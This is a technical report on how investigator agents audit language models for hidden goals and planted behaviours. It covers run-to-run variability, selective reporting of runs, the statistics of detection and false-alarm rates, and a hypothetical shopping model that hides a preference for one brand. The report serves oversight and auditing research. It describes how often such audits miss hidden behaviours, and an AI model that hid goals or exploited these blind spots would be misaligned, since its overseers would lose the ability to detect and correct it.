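# Run-to-run variability and selective reporting in automated interpretability investigations

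## How an automated interpretability investigation works and where choices enter

Interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network produces its outputs. A large language model consists of billions of numbers adjusted during training. Nobody wrote down the rules it follows, so researchers have to infer them from the model's answers and from its activations, the intermediate values it computes while producing those answers. The work is slow because a researcher has to guess why the model gives a certain answer, design an experiment, look at the result and revise the guess. In automated interpretability, another language model does some or all of this work.

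An investigator agent is a language model that is given tools and told to find out how another model, the target model, behaves or why. A run is one complete investigation, from the first prompt to the final report. Two runs of the same agent on the same target can produce different reports, and someone with several reports can choose which to show. Selective reporting means presenting some runs or analyses and omitting others because of what they found.

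The method is new. In 2023 Bills and colleagues used a language model to write descriptions of single neurons, but people still decided which experiments to run. In 2024 Rott Shaham and colleagues introduced an agent that designed its own experiments and refined its hypotheses based on the results. In July 2025 the AI company Anthropic described an investigator agent that looks for hidden goals in a target model, and said it was using such agents to help audit its own frontier models.

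### One investigation, from prompt to report

In an invented case, a consumer regulator suspects that the language model behind a retailer's shopping assistant favours the products of one appliance maker, Brennick. The regulator's staff use an investigator agent to examine the model.

An investigation begins with a prompt that describes the target, lists the tools and explains how to call them. The agent replies with a tool call, a short piece of structured text that ordinary software executes before adding the result to the agent's context. For example, the first call might ask the target twenty times to recommend a kettle, and the target recommends the Brennick brand twelve times. The agent then writes down three hypotheses: the target favours Brennick, it favours expensive kettles, or it favours whichever product is listed first. To distinguish between them, the agent swaps the brand names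 in two product descriptions and changes nothing else. If the recommendation follows the brand name, that supports the first hypothesis. After a few more rounds, the agent writes its report.

Real agents work in much the same way. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, built one on Claude Opus 4.1 to explain what single components of small language models do. In each round, the agent analysed the latest results, stated three to five hypotheses and proposed the next experiments with a reason for each. It averaged 14.2 tool calls over 4.5 rounds per component, and chose when to end a run by writing a final hypothesis and calling no more tools. The agent in *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) has a budget instead. It investigates models with a planted behaviour, which researchers trained in so that the right answer is known.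 Once it has written 25,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), a further prompt makes it narrow its findings to ten predictions. In a published Anthropic example that resembles the Brennick case, an agent used interpretability tools to form the hypothesis that a target model over-recommended bottled water, then checked and found that it did.

### The tools

Some tools only send prompts to the target language model and return its replies, while others read or change its activations, which the model computes layer by layer.

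A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites the activations of one layer as a combination of a few "features" from a long list. Many features respond to something recognisable, such as a brand name, and another language model often writes their labels. The logit lens applies the target's own final step to activations from a middle layer, which gives a ranking of the words the target would be most likely to output if it stopped there. Activation patching tests whether a component affects the answer by replacing its output with the value it had on a different prompt and measuring how the answer changes. A steering vector is usually the difference between the activations on two contrasting sets of prompts, such as honest and dishonest ones. The tool adds this vector to the target's activations to push its answers towards one side of the contrast. An attribution score estimates how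 much each input word or internal component contributed to a particular output, typically from how fast the output changes when that word or component changes slightly.

The evidence so far is against assuming that agents learn more by inspecting a target's internals than by talking to it. Sheshadri and colleagues found that their agent did best with tools that only prompt the target. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) had agents predict how editing the prompt would change a target's behaviour. Agents with activation-reading tools predicted no better than agents that just read the transcript. Tools that read internals also have settings, and each one adds a choice to the investigation.

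### Three sources of variation

Variation first enters through the agent's own sampling. At each step, a language model gives every possible next token a score, and software turns the scores into probabilities and draws one token. The probability of token i is exp(z_i/T) divided by the sum of exp(z_j/T) over all tokens j, where z is the score and T is a setting called temperature. Lowering the temperature makes the highest-scoring token more likely. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives a toy example in which a customer-support agent has four possible next actions with scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. The agent picks the top action 64% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 87% of the time at 0.5. A different draw might change only the wording of a chatbot's reply, but it can change an agent's tool call, and with it the result that comes back and everything the agent writes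 afterwards. Early draws can matter a lot because an agent may stick with its first hypotheses, as Anthropic's investigator tended to do.

The target model's answers are also sampled. Suppose it has no preference between a Brennick kettle and a rival's, and picks each half the time. Over ten questions, it will pick Brennick three to seven times with about 90% probability. An agent that sees seven has reason to investigate a preference for Brennick, while one that sees three may drop the question or start to suspect a preference for the rival.

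The tools also involve choices, such as which layer to read, which prompts to read it on, what threshold separates signal from noise, and which random examples to use. For their sparse autoencoder tool, Sheshadri and colleagues read layer 50 on 50 generic prompts, kept the top 50 features at each token, and discarded positions where a language model judged the features too incoherent. They applied their steering vectors at layer 40. Other settings would also have been reasonable. Haklay and colleagues re-examined a case that shows how much the prompts alone can matter. Earlier researchers had described one attention head, a component that draws information from earlier tokens, as a "previous-token head". The agent's experiments did not consistently show that pattern, so the team tried 150 passages of general text. The head attended most strongly to the previous token in only 42% of them.

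Unlike sampling, tool choices can affect the results without making the runs disagree. If the regulator fixes the layer and the prompts once and then runs the agent twenty times, those choices will bias all twenty runs in the same direction, and the agreement will look like confirmation. The agent's memory can have a similar effect. Haklay and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.1 could list the parts of one well-known circuit, and their functions, without running any experiment. An agent that had read news stories about Brennick's marketing deals might reach the same conclusion every time, regardless of what the target did.

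### Why temperature zero does not settle it

Setting the temperature to zero turns off sampling, so the software always takes the token with the highest score. With this method, called greedy decoding, the same prompt often gives the same text, but it isn't guaranteed to.

A language model can produce different text from the same prompt because computers round as they add, so the order of addition affects the result. With three significant digits, (1000 − 1000) + 0.4 gives 0.4, while 1000 + (−1000 + 0.4) gives 0, because the bracket rounds back to −1000. A server that runs a language model processes many users' requests in a batch, and *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that fast software picks its order of summation according to the shape of the batch. The model's scores for possible next tokens can then differ in their last digits. This usually has no effect, but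 when two tokens are nearly tied, it can change which one is selected, and all later text then follows from a different token. In a September 2025 post on *Connectionism*, the research blog of the AI lab Thinking Machines, Horace He wrote that the main reason nearly all such services give varying outputs is that their load, and therefore their batch size, varies (quoted in Willison 2025).

*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a test that ran one fixed prompt through the model Qwen3-8B with greedy decoding, alone and in four kinds of batch. In a batch of eight identical prompts, the output diverged from the solo output at token 58, while in the three larger batches it matched. This shows that batching can change the output, but not how often it does. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) gives a better idea of the size of the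 effect, comparing greedy decoding across 12 combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size. With a common 16-bit number format, one reasoning model's accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems had a standard deviation of up to 9% across the combinations. With a 32-bit format, the variation almost vanished.

Engineers have largely solved the problem of exact repetition for people who run their own servers. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes software that computes each request in the same way whatever the batch, with an average slowdown of about 34%. It also accepts a fixed seed for the random draws, which makes runs repeatable at temperatures above zero. A regulator who reaches the target through a developer's commercial service cannot control how requests are computed. Some services accept a seed, but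 Hydari and Iqbal note that they may offer only best-effort repetition.

Even if someone else could replay the Brennick run exactly and get the same report, they would not know whether the agent would have written that report if its instructions had said "prefers" instead of "favours".

### The forking paths

Forking paths are defensible choices that can shape an investigation's conclusion when someone makes them after seeing results. In the Brennick case, they come in roughly this order.

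1. The claim. "Favours Brennick" could mean that the target recommends Brennick more often than its rivals, or more often than its market share would suggest, or in warmer words.
2. The target. The developer may offer several versions of the model, and the retailer's standing instructions may themselves mention Brennick. Somebody decides whether to leave those instructions in.
3. The agent: its underlying model, its own instructions and its budget. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, gave theirs 15 turns and charged two turns for each request to a tool that looks inside the target. A different price would have bought a different mix of evidence.
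4. The prompts. Kettles or dishwashers, which rivals, at what prices.
5. The tool settings: layer, threshold, and the random draw of examples.
6. The reading of the output. A feature with the label "premium kitchen brands" responds to Brennick's name. That could be a sign of favouritism, or it could just mean that the target knows what Brennick sells.
7. Which hypothesis to pursue, and which to drop.
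8. The test. How many questions to ask, whether an answer that recommends two brands counts, what to do with refusals, and how large a gap is large enough.
9. When to stop.
10. What goes into the report, and, if there were several runs, which of them anyone gets to read.

With only two reasonable options at each step there are already 1,024 possible investigations.

The name comes from the statisticians Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, who took it from a story by Borges. Writing about psychology experiments, they argued that a researcher who runs a single test in good faith can still have a multiple-comparisons problem if different data would have led to a different test. Their example is a study of whether Democrats and Republicans do better or worse on a mathematics test depending on whether its questions concern health care or the military. A difference only among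 men would fit the theory, as would a difference only among women, or one that appears in the health-care questions but not the military ones. A researcher who sees the pattern among men and tests it has run one test, but other patterns would have led to other tests. Gelman (2018), in *Forking paths come from choices in data processing*, later called this "multiple potential testing" and added that decisions about how to clean and code the data contribute to the problem just as much as decisions about analysis.

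Gelman and Loken distinguished this from fishing, in which someone runs many tests and reports the best. Suppose the regulator's staff order twenty runs, two implicate Brennick's supposed ally, and the staff send only those two to the lawyers. A full count of the runs would expose this deliberate cherry-picking. Now suppose there is one run, the agent finds nothing about the kettles, and a member of staff notices that the coffee machines look odd and asks the agent to concentrate on them. Nobody has hidden anything, but if the kettles had looked odd, the report would have been about kettles, and a count of one run doesn't reveal this.

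An investigator agent can also select among results itself, within a single run, before anyone sees them. Haklay and colleagues' agent proposes three to five hypotheses a round, so by the end it will have written down a dozen or more, many of them revisions of earlier ones, and it reports one. If the Brennick agent tries eight product categories and writes up the one that shows a gap, it has fished for a result, even though the staff ran it once and chose nothing. The staff may honestly believe they are seeing the result of one test. They could learn otherwise only from the full record of the run, with its prompts, tool calls, outputs and abandoned hypotheses.

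Exploration is still legitimate. Gelman and Loken say that good scientists refine their hypotheses in light of the data, and that the problem shrinks where real differences are large and measurements precise. A reader who replied to Gelman's 2018 post described a set of tumour data with a strong effect for the day of the week on which doctors took the biopsy, because Friday's samples sat in a freezer until Monday. No one would have written that hypothesis down beforehand. An agent confined to a plan fixed in advance would miss a similar effect in a target model, and finding the unexpected is much of the reason for using an agent. But testing a pattern on new data is easier here than in psychology. A psychologist has to recruit new participants, while the regulator can put a thousand new questions about coffee machines to the target the same afternoon, so the effort of checking is a poor excuse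 for reporting the exploration as if it were the test.

This matters more when the finding is evidence that a developer broke a rule. Suppose a law forbids shopping assistants to favour a brand without telling the customer. The regulator produces a run in which the agent found favouritism, supported by a feature, a steering experiment and a table of recommendations. The developer replies with a run of the same agent on the same model that found nothing. Both reports can accurately describe their runs. Each side has a reason to prefer its own result and could have run the agent many more times than it admits. The developer, who controls the target model, can usually do so more cheaply and with better access. A court that sees only the two reports cannot tell whether the model really prefers Brennick or the regulator's run happened to use ten kettle questions that made it look that way. It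 also cannot rule out that the developer kept running the agent until it found nothing.

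## What probability theory says about repeating runs and reporting some of them

A court that has one report from each side can estimate how strong the reports are as evidence if it knows three numbers. The detection rate, p, is the share of runs that report the behaviour when the target has it. The false-alarm rate, q, is the share that report it when the target does not have it. The run count, k, is the number of runs done for each report. Below, a "hit" is a run that reports the behaviour, and a "clean" run is one that does not.

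The worked example uses p = 0.13, the rate at which Anthropic's investigator agent found a hidden goal in single runs. The other value, q = 0.05, is an assumption.

### More runs, more hits of both kinds

Running an unreliable agent many times raises the chance that at least one run reports a behaviour that is present. If each run reports it with probability p and the runs are independent, all k runs miss it with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance that at least one reports it is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p = 0.13, that chance is 50% for five runs, 75% for ten and 94% for twenty.

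The same derivation works for a target that lacks the behaviour, with q in place of p. The chance of at least one false alarm is 23% in five runs, 40% in ten and 64% in twenty. In fifty runs, the chance that the agent reports the behaviour at least once is 99.9% if the target has it and 92% if it doesn't.

The formula also assumes that p is the same for every target, and it usually isn't. Suppose half of all hidden behaviours have a detection rate of 26% and the agent never detects the other half. The average is still 13%, but ten runs now find a behaviour 48% of the time instead of 75%. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026), a small language model solved the average mathematics problem 27% of the time. If all the problems were equally hard, it would have a 96% chance of at least one success in ten tries. The measured solve rates give 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of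 the 128 problems. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports a similar gap for a coding agent that solved 34.4% of its tasks in a single run. With equal, independent chances, five runs would have produced at least one success on 88% of tasks, but the measured figure was 52.9%. A regulator who plans ten runs using an average detection rate will therefore tend to overestimate what they can find.

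### What a hit is worth

A likelihood ratio measures the strength of a piece of evidence by dividing the probability of seeing it if the accusation is true by the probability of seeing it if the accusation is false. A ratio of 1 supports neither side, and a ratio below 1 favours the accused. Forensic scientists report evidence this way. The University of Dundee's *Communicating uncertainty* notes that the UK's forensic regulator and the European network of forensic institutes agree on this approach, and gives the example of fibres that are 50 times more probable under one account of where something happened than under another.

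For x hits in k independent runs, the ratio is

(p/q)^x × ((1 − p)/(1 − q))^(k − x),

which in the worked example is 2.6^x × 0.916^(k − x). Each hit multiplies the odds of guilt by 2.6, and each clean run shrinks them by about 8%. To get the new odds, multiply the ratio by the odds before the evidence. The last column of the table does this for a court that starts out thinking there is a 20% chance that the shopping assistant favours Brennick.

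| What the court learns | Likelihood ratio | 20% becomes |
|---|---|---|
| One hit, taken as the only run | 2.6 | 39% |
| Exactly one hit in ten runs | 1.2 | 23% |
| At least one hit in ten runs | 1.9 | 32% |
| Four hits in ten runs | 27 | 87% |
| Exactly one hit in twenty runs | 0.49 | 11% |
| One clean run, taken as the only run | 0.92 | 19% |
| Ten clean runs in ten | 0.41 | 9% |

The first and fifth rows can describe the same document. If a regulator gets one hit in twenty runs, that is evidence that the developer is innocent, because even this weak agent should get more hits against a guilty target. If the regulator shows only the hit and leaves out the other nineteen runs, it looks like evidence of guilt. One hit in about twelve runs would favor neither conclusion.

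Whether to use the probability of "exactly one" hit or "at least one" depends on what the regulator discloses. If the regulator hands over everything, a single hit means that the other nine runs were clean. If the regulator always shows one hit and says only that there were ten runs, the court has to allow for hits it hasn't seen, and the ratio is 0.75/0.40, or 1.9. The ratio falls as k grows, to 1.5 for twenty runs and 1.1 for fifty, so a court that doesn't know k can't calculate it.

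An honest regulator who made only one run suffers from this too. Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, analyse a sender who publishes the result of one experiment and can then run more in private, showing only the results that help. A reader with what they call a naive belief assumes that the sender has disclosed every result, while a more sceptical reader discounts the disclosed results. In their model, the lack of commitment hurts the sender only if the reader is unsure how many extra experiments the sender could have run. If the reader knows the maximum, the sender can run that many, disclose every outcome and so prove that nothing is missing. This is hard to do with investigator agents, because another run needs only computing time and outsiders rarely know how much of it a party has.

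All of these ratios depend heavily on q. If the true false-alarm rate were 0.10, four hits in ten would be worth 2.3 instead of 27, and if it were 0.02, they would be worth about 870. Anyone quoting a ratio for an agent's finding therefore has to say where q came from, which means running the agent on control models known not to have the behaviour. DNA laboratories have similar requirements. SWGDAM, a US working group on DNA analysis methods, states in its guidelines that likelihood ratios "exist in distributions", and that a laboratory must disclose which reporting option it used and keep every value it calculated.

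### Selection by the defence

The developer's clean run is very weak evidence that the behaviour is absent, because this agent misses a real behaviour 87% of the time. The run multiplies the odds that the behaviour is present by 0.92. Ten clean runs multiply those odds by 0.41, provided there were no other runs.

Selecting favourable runs is even easier for the developer. Suppose the developer makes ten runs, gets four hits and submits only the six clean runs. Taken at face value, those six have a likelihood ratio of 0.59, which mildly favours the developer. The full set has a likelihood ratio of 27 against the developer. With a detection rate of 13%, a developer who runs the agent a few times will nearly always get a clean run, whether or not the model favours Brennick, so the existence of a clean run gives the court almost no evidence either way.

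The same problem arises in court with expert witnesses. An American litigant can consult several experts and disclose only the most favourable opinion, which Gelbach (2014) called expert mining in *Expert Mining and Required Disclosure*. Robertson replied that expert mining is one part of a broader problem of expert bias. Similarly, a complete count of interpretability runs would not correct any slant in the prompts that all the runs used.

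### Rules for combining runs

Pooling means combining several runs into one conclusion, either by a stated rule or by giving the reports to another agent. The simplest rule counts any hit as a finding. A stricter rule requires a majority or some fixed number of hits. The worked example gives the following results for independent runs.

| Rule | Detects a real behaviour | Accuses an innocent target | Worth of a positive | Worth of a negative |
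|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any hit in 10 | 75% | 40% | 1.9 | 0.41 |
| At least 2 in 10 | 38% | 8.6% | 4.4 | 0.68 |
| At least 3 in 10 | 13% | 1.2% | 11 | 0.88 |
| Majority of 10 | 0.06% | 0.0003% | about 230 | 1.0 |
| At least 6 in 50 | 65% | 3.8% | 17 | 0.37 |

Majority voting fails badly here. By the Condorcet jury theorem, a majority of independent voters becomes more reliable as the number of voters grows, provided each voter is right more than half the time. An agent with a 13% detection rate is usually wrong about a guilty target, so adding runs makes its majority more likely to be wrong. The hit rate is 13% for guilty targets and 5% for innocent ones, so the threshold has to be between those rates. Six hits in fifty runs is 12%, which is why the last row has both a useful detection rate and few false alarms. The party also has to fix the threshold before it sees the count. Otherwise it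 can get two hits and then set the threshold at two.

Counting hits ignores the content of the reports. An outer agent that reads all of them can notice that three runs found the same brand effect in different ways, or that a hit depends on one odd conversation. Anthropic's agent found the hidden goal in 42% of attempts when an outer agent aggregated many parallel runs, compared with 13% without aggregation. But calculating a likelihood ratio also requires the outer agent's false-alarm rate, which would need to be measured on control models in the same way.

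Even when repeated runs produce a correct report, someone still has to identify it. On the same kind of mathematics problems, Iyengar shows that a model's many attempts included a correct answer 98% of the time, while the majority answer was right about 43% of the time. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that at least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of questions. A majority vote was correct on 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%.

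Having the second agent check each report several times can lower precision, the share of accepted reports that are true. Suppose each true report has an 80% chance of passing a single check, and 20% of false reports pass. Passing one check then multiplies the odds that a report is true by four. Now suppose a third of the false reports are plausible enough to pass a check 60% of the time, and the rest never pass. A majority vote over many checks will accept nearly all the true reports, but also nearly all the plausible false ones, so about a third of false reports get through and the multiplier falls from four to three. Iyengar proves that repeated checking lowers precision whenever it raises the acceptance rate of wrong answers by a larger factor than that of right answers. Panels of language-model judges met this condition on one of the two benchmarks he tested.

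### Runs that share their errors

Runs of one agent share a language model, instructions, tools and settings, so they tend to go wrong on the same targets. Let ρ be the correlation between the results of two runs across many targets. The variance of the share of hits in k runs is then

p(1 − p)/k × (1 + (k − 1)ρ),

as *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) sets out. With n independent runs it would be p(1 − p)/n. Setting the two equal gives the effective sample size, n = k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ). Sixteen runs with ρ = 0.3 count as 16/5.5, or about three. A hundred runs count as 3.3, and no number of runs can get past 1/ρ, which is also 3.3.

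Correlation between runs on the same target can remove most of the evidential value of a high count. Suppose the average hit rates are still 13% and 5%, but the rate varies from target to target following a beta distribution (the usual choice), with ρ = 0.3. Four hits in ten runs then give a likelihood ratio of about 2.6 instead of 27, the same as one hit in a single run. The ratio falls because the agent is prone to false hits on some innocent targets, and on those it can easily score four in ten.

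Measurements on language models used as judges suggest that a correlation of 0.3 is realistic. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families label a thousand pairs of sentences and compared the labels with those of 100 human annotators. The models' errors correlated at 0.39, which made the nine judges equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. When the judges were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with the 99.99% expected if their errors were independent. More sophisticated ways of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap in accuracy between the panel and independent judges.

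Runs may be more strongly correlated when the models are better. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), ten open-weight judges with a correlation of 0.21 counted as 3.5 independent judges, while three more accurate frontier judges from different companies had a correlation of 0.56 and counted as 1.4. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found stronger correlation among accurate models, and among models from the same developer. These judges answered set questions and did not run investigations, so the figures don't transfer directly. But most of the judges were different models, and runs of a single agent have more in common. Hossain and colleagues also caution that the effective sample size summarises lost information and doesn't predict the accuracy of a majority vote.

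A bias that every run shares is the extreme case, and rerunning can't remove it. If the agent reports favouritism only because of news stories it has read, ten hits in ten have a likelihood ratio of 1, because an innocent target would have produced the same hits. Treating the runs as independent would wrongly give 2.6^10, about 14,000. Even a small chance of a shared bias limits the evidence that repetition can provide. If there is a 2% chance that a fault in the set-up makes every run accuse an innocent target, unanimous hits have a probability of at least 0.02 under innocence, so the likelihood ratio can't exceed 50 however many runs agree. Near that limit, the regulator would learn more by changing the prompts, the tools or the underlying model than by rerunning the agent.

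### Stopping at a hit

Suppose the regulator runs the agent until it reports favouritism and then stops. This takes about eight runs on average with a guilty target and about twenty with an innocent one. Because a hit eventually comes in both cases, "We kept going until it found something" has a likelihood ratio of exactly 1. The number of runs it took is more informative. A hit on the first run has a ratio of 2.6, which favours guilt, while a first hit on the twentieth has a ratio of 0.49, which favours innocence. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling (2024)* describes a related pattern in coding tasks, where the easy tasks are solved within a few attempts and an apparent success on the remaining harder ones is more likely to be false.

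Conventional significance tests assume a sample size fixed in advance, and their stated error rates no longer hold if someone keeps checking the data as they come in. Patra and Jha (2026), in *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees*, simulated studies comparing two groups that did not differ. They tested the data up to 100 times per study and stopped as soon as the result passed the usual 5% threshold. This produced a false finding of a difference in 37.6% of studies, compared with 2.2% for a procedure based on e-values.

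An e-value is a non-negative number calculated from the data whose average is at most 1 if there is nothing to find. It works like a bet. The regulator starts with one unit of money and stakes all of it on each run, multiplying it by 2.6 after a hit and by 0.916 after a clean run. Against an innocent target, the average multiplier is 0.05 × 2.6 + 0.95 × 0.916, which is 1, so the game is fair. By Ville's inequality, the chance of ever turning one unit into 20 in a fair game is at most 1 in 20. The regulator can therefore look after every run, stop whenever it likes, and accuse the developer once the stake reaches 20, with at most a 5% chance of accusing an innocent developer.

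The regulator's stake is the likelihood ratio described earlier. *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs* (2026) points out that this kind of test is equivalent to Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test without the lower limit at which it accepts innocence. The multiplication can also continue across experiments. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) explains that a second team can decide to continue after seeing the first team's evidence and update the same total.

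This protection takes time. With p = 0.13 and q = 0.05, the stake against a guilty target takes about 70 runs on average to reach 20. The bet is fair only if q is 0.05 on every run, whatever the earlier runs showed. A bias shared across runs makes it unfair, and so does leaving out the runs that lost money.

Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications*, used agents that designed and ran their own statistical tests. Their system converted each result into an e-value and multiplied the e-values together, aiming for a false-alarm rate of 10%. On three datasets, the rate was between 8% and 10%. Combining the same kind of results with Fisher's method, a standard technique that assumes independent tests, gave 17% to 31%. When the team removed a step that discarded tests irrelevant to the main hypothesis, the rate rose to between 13%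 and 34% even with e-values. Multiplying e-values controls the error from combining results, but not the error from including irrelevant tests.

The developer can place the opposite bet, and 35 clean runs in a row would bring its value to 20. That would be evidence against a behaviour this agent detects 13% of the time, but a subtler behaviour could still be present. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, build this asymmetry into their method. One of their two tests checks whether the system has a failure, and it can end as soon as the evidence is strong enough. The other checks whether the auditor's strategy would ever find one, and they prove that no valid test can usefully answer that before the auditor has used up a budget set in advance. Even then, the system has passed only that auditor's search, and a weak auditor passes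 nearly every system.

### Many hypotheses in one run

If the tests are independent, an agent that tests eight product categories at a 5% false-alarm rate each has a 34% chance of finding at least one false gap. The formula is again 1 − (1 − q)^k, but k is now the number of hypotheses instead of the number of runs. With twenty hypotheses, the chance rises to 64%.

One remedy is to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false findings among those reported. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure does this using p-values. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there is no effect. The procedure sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last position j where the p-value is at most j × 0.05/m, and reports everything up to that position. Suppose the Brennick agent gets p-values of 0.003, 0.011, 0.020, 0.045 and four much larger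 values. Four of the eight are below 0.05, but the limits for the first four positions are 0.006, 0.0125, 0.019 and 0.025, so the procedure keeps only the first two.

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure works when tests are independent or positively related. The hypotheses in a run often grow out of one another, so it is hard to know how their tests are related. Patra and Jha describe a version for e-values that holds under any dependence, but it requires large e-values. With eight hypotheses, a single finding needs an e-value of at least 160, and two findings need at least 80 each. Both versions require the total number of hypotheses, including every one the agent tried and dropped. Neither accounts for the tests the agent would have run if the data had looked different.

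### Whether a verified hit needs any of this

A natural objection to this arithmetic is that if an agent finds a real defect, anyone can check it, so it doesn't matter how many runs failed to find it. Similarly, a programmer who reports a bug that crashes the program every time doesn't need to say how long the search took.

For some findings this is right. Suppose one of fifty runs reports that the target favours Brennick coffee machines. The regulator writes a thousand new questions, each asking the target to choose between a Brennick machine and an equivalent one, listed in random order, and decides in advance what will count. The target picks Brennick 600 times. If it had no preference, the probability of a result at least that lopsided would be below one in a billion, and chance would be a poor explanation even if the agent had tried a million hypotheses. The other 49 runs no longer matter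 to whether the gap exists, because the new data played no part in the search.

The objection has less force when the check is weak. If the regulator sends twenty doubtful leads to a fresh test with a 5% false-alarm rate, there is again a 64% chance that at least one false lead passes, so the number of leads tested still matters. Checks also vary in which errors they can catch. *Large Language Monkeys (2024)* contrasts proof checkers with the unit tests that programmers use, which are less comprehensive and can pass incorrect code or fail correct code. *Theorist Toolbox (2026)* discusses a protocol in which one AI system attacks another's economic theory. It treats a theory's survival as "evidence, not proof", since an error that both systems share would go undetected.

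A result can also pass a check and still be weak evidence for the claim. Given ten thousand attempts, an agent may find a strange prompt that makes any shopping assistant praise Brennick. Everyone who tries the prompt gets the same result, but the search would also have succeeded on a model that doesn't favour Brennick, so the likelihood ratio for favouritism is close to 1. The claim must also be no broader than the test. A thousand questions about coffee machines can confirm a preference only in that category, which may be the one out of eight where the agent happened to see a gap.

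It helps to separate findings that someone else can confirm from those that rest on the agent's interpretation. "The target chooses Brennick in 60% of matched pairs" can be confirmed because it predicts the results of new questions, which a person who distrusts the agent can ask. "Adding this vector to the activations raises the share to 80%" can also be confirmed. "This feature represents favouritism" and "the model is hiding a preference for Brennick" are interpretations, and repeating the measurements behind them reproduces the numbers without settling what they mean. Part of an interpretation can often be turned into a prediction and tested. For the rest, a reader has little to go on except how often the agent makes such claims about models for which they are true, how often it makes them about models for which they are false, and how many times the agent was run.

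## Repeated runs of the same agent on the same model

The calculations above assume values for the agent's detection rate, its false-alarm rate and the correlation between its runs. To measure any of them, researchers have to hold the target model fixed and repeat the investigation. Repetition measures reliability, which in statistics means how closely results agree when nothing relevant has changed. Reliable results are not necessarily valid, meaning correct, because an agent that writes the same wrong report every time is still perfectly reliable.

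### Five runs on an easy rule and a hard one

Wang and colleagues ran one agent five times on each of two target models. Both targets were versions of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google language model, trained to give a yes-or-no answer on whether to buy a car, given its year, price, interior and other attributes. Each followed a planted decision tree, a series of questions about the car that leads to the answer. The easy rule depended only on whether the car dated from 2010 or earlier. The hard rule combined fuel economy, interior and horsepower.

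In each run, GPT-5.1 read ten of the target's decisions, along with attribution scores for each attribute of the car, and wrote down the rule it inferred. GPT-4.1 then used this rule to predict the target's decisions on 90 other cars. The run's accuracy is the share of these predictions that were correct.

All five runs found the easy rule and scored 1.00, differing only in wording. On the hard rule, the results were as follows.

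| Run | Attributes in the agent's rule | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | interior, price | 0.76 |
| 2 | interior, price, fuel economy | 0.87 |
| 3 | interior, condition, drivetrain | 0.47 |
| 4 | fuel economy | 0.57 |
| 5 | interior, price | 0.77 |
| Planted rule | fuel economy, interior, horsepower | |

No run mentioned horsepower, and three of the five relied on price, which isn't in the planted rule. Ten decisions are so few that several wrong rules can fit them. Someone who kept only the points on which most runs agreed would conclude that the target uses interior and price, and would be wrong about price.

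The best of the five runs scored 0.87, so reporting it alone would overstate the agent's mean accuracy of 0.69 by 18 percentage points. Wang and colleagues used a trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest runs and averages the other three. Here it gives 0.70. Across all pairs of these five runs, the better run averages 0.79 and the worse one 0.59. If a regulator and a developer each made two runs, and one reported the better run while the other reported the worse, their accuracies would differ by 20 points on average for the same agent and the same target.

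Showing only run 2 is misleading if the claim is that the agent recovers hidden rules with 87% accuracy, because the agent's average is much lower. The other four runs hardly matter if the claim is only about how well run 2's rule predicts the target's decisions, since anyone can check that on new cars. Even a rule that predicts well can name the wrong attribute, as run 2's did with price.

Wang and colleagues say that repeating each trial and taking a trimmed mean reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Averaging also works only on scores, so a regulator who wants to know what the shopping assistant does would still have five different rules.

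Five runs is also a small sample. An agent that found the easy rule only 55% of the time would have a 5% chance of finding it five times in a row. For the hard rule, a standard 95% confidence interval for the agent's long-run mean accuracy runs from 0.49 to 0.89. Wang and colleagues presented the two targets as illustrations, so the results show that runs can differ this much, but not how often they do. Wang and colleagues attribute the differences to the model that writes the rule. That model read its evidence once and designed no experiments, so an agent that chooses its own tests has more ways to vary.

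An agent's repeatability also depends on the target. For each of 80 planted rules, Wang and colleagues calculated how well the best single attribute could reproduce it. The average fell from 100% for rules that were one-level trees to 71% for four-level trees. Among trees of the same depth, agents were more accurate when the best single attribute reproduced the rule more closely, with rank correlations between 0.59 and 0.78 for the eight agents that used a language model. One three-level tree depended only on whether the car was used, and every method recovered it exactly. An agent's consistency on simple planted rules is therefore a poor guide to its consistency on a preference for Brennick that appears only for some products at some prices.

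The planted rules come from *Pando* (2026), a benchmark that gives up some realism so that the right answer is known. *Pando* argues that methods which struggle in a simplified setting are unlikely to succeed in a real audit. That is reasonable for rules of similar complexity, but a strong, simple behaviour in a real model might be easier to find and show up in every run.

### The same feature, scored five times

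Investigator agents often use tools that are themselves unstable, such as sparse autoencoders with machine-written feature labels. Researchers usually judge these labels by an automatic score. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) tested how repeatable the scores are by rerunning the scoring procedure while changing one part at a time.

In this procedure, a language model reads up to ten passages to which a feature responds strongly and writes a description of one or two sentences. Another model then scores the description in one of four ways:

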